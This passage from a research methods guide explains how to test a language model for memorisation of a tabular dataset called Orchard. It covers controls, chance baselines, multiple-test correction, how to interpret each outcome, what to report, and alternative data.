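The number of rows determines how much a negative result can show. If the model gets none of n rows right, the 95% upper limit on its true success rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This is 11% for 25 rows and 1.2% for 250, so the researcher tests 250.

A positive control shows whether the prompt and the service let the model recite anything. Good choices are the opening rows of Adult for the header test, Iris for row completion, and the Titanic names for feature completion. The control has to work for the model under test. One model that Silvestri and colleagues tested completed only 1 of 250 Iris rows, so Iris would have been useless as a control for it. Even a successful control doesn't show that the test would detect memorisation of Orchard, which probably has far fewer copies on the web than Iris.

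For a negative control, the researcher changes the last digits of the measurements in a copy of Orchard and runs the same tests on it. A model that has memorised the original may continue the altered file with the original rows, so the researcher compares the answers with both versions. A newer table with similar columns is a useful second control. New rounds of an old survey work well, such as the 2023 edition of the Spanish disability survey, which Hod and colleagues used alongside the 2020 edition. Both the file and the data in it must be new. One of the "new" tables in *LLMTabBench*, for example, contains star measurements in the style of the Hipparcos catalogue, which dates from 1997.

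The results for Orchard are as follows.

| Test | Orchard | Altered copy | Known table | Expected on Orchard by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Header | Next 6 rows exact | No rows exact | Next 20 rows exact (Adult) | No rows |
| Row completion | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 118 of 136 (Iris) | Fewer than 1 |
| Feature completion | 6 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 231 of 250 (Titanic names) | 0.2 |
| First token | 84 of 250 | 79 of 250 | 127 of 136 (Iris) | 77.5 |

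Six correct trunk measurements out of 250 is a low score, but a model guessing with a 0.08% success rate would get six or more right in fewer than one in ten million runs of the test. The true guessing rate may be higher, because a tree's age and variety narrow the range of likely sizes. At a rate of 0.5%, the probability of six or more correct guesses would still be only about 0.2%. The first-token score is not evidence of memorisation, because guessing at the baseline rate would do at least as well about 20% of the time.

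With four tests, the researcher also has to correct for the extra chances of a false alarm. Holm's method checks whether the smallest p-value is below 0.05/4, the next below 0.05/3, and so on, and stops at the first that fails. The feature completion result passes easily. If the researcher had run the four tests on three models, the correction would have to cover all twelve tests, including any that went unpublished.

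The last step is to check where the six trees appear in the file. If they were among the first ten rows, they would add little to the header result. Here they come from all over the file, so the model must have been trained on at least some of the later rows in some form. Its failure to complete whole rows doesn't contradict this, because it may have learned the values without learning the order of the trees.

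### What each outcome supports

| Outcome | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|
| The model recites rows or nearly unique values from the body of the file, but not from the controls it can't have seen | Those rows were in the training data in some form. The model's score on this table is not a safe measure of prediction on new data. |
| It recites only the opening rows | It saw the top of the file, perhaps in a notebook. It may or may not have seen the rest. |
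| It knows only the column names, permitted values or typical rows | It has dataset knowledge, which may come from a description of the table. |
| It recites nothing from this table, but recites the positive control | It rarely or never reproduces these rows under these settings. It may still have been trained on them. |
| It recites nothing from either table | The test is uninformative, because it may be unable to detect memorisation in this model. |
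| It completes the altered or new table just as often | The test can't distinguish recall from guessing. |
| It refuses, or a filter stops the answer | There is no result for that row. The tester should count it separately. |

Nnona's test of Adult belongs in the second row, and the American survey from Hod and colleagues' study belongs in the third. Orchard belongs in the first row, although the model recited only about 2% of the values. The tester still doesn't know how much exposure raised the model's score.

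### What to report

Readers need enough detail to repeat the test and to judge a negative result:

- where the file came from, its checksum, and any changes to it
- the share of duplicate rows, whether the row order is random, and how often the most common value occurs in the tested column
- the exact model version, the service, and the dates of the test
- the temperature, number of attempts per row, reasoning setting, tools and limit on answer length
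- the full prompts, including the example rows, and whether the tester chose them before seeing any results
- the number of correct answers and attempts for every test, with refusals and cut-off answers listed separately
- the chance baseline, the results for both kinds of control, and the correction for multiple tests

Reporting the test needn't take much space. Nnona reports the package version, model, main settings, number of queries, counts and classifier baselines in one paragraph. The raw answers can go in a supplementary file, where other researchers can check them for scoring errors.

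### Which data to use instead

If a model recites the table, the researcher should look for other data. This is also sensible if the test finds no sign of memorisation but the table is old and famous. A table collected after the model's training ended is usually the best replacement, but it is only useful for a limited time, because later models may be trained on it.

A private table can stay usable for evaluation longer. Before sending it to an API, the researcher should check that the provider won't train on the prompts and that nobody described in the data was promised that it would stay in-house. Other researchers can't repeat the evaluation without access to the data, so it helps to report results on a public table too.

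When a study must use a particular old table, the researcher can score the model on the original and on a perturbed copy, and train a conventional classifier on each to check that the changes haven't made the task harder. The perturbed score is safer to report, though it may still be too high if the model recognises the altered rows.

When the model's task is to generate data, the researcher can also search its output for real rows. Nnona compared the synthetic records from *CoRTeC* with all 32,561 rows of the Adult training file and found no exact copies.
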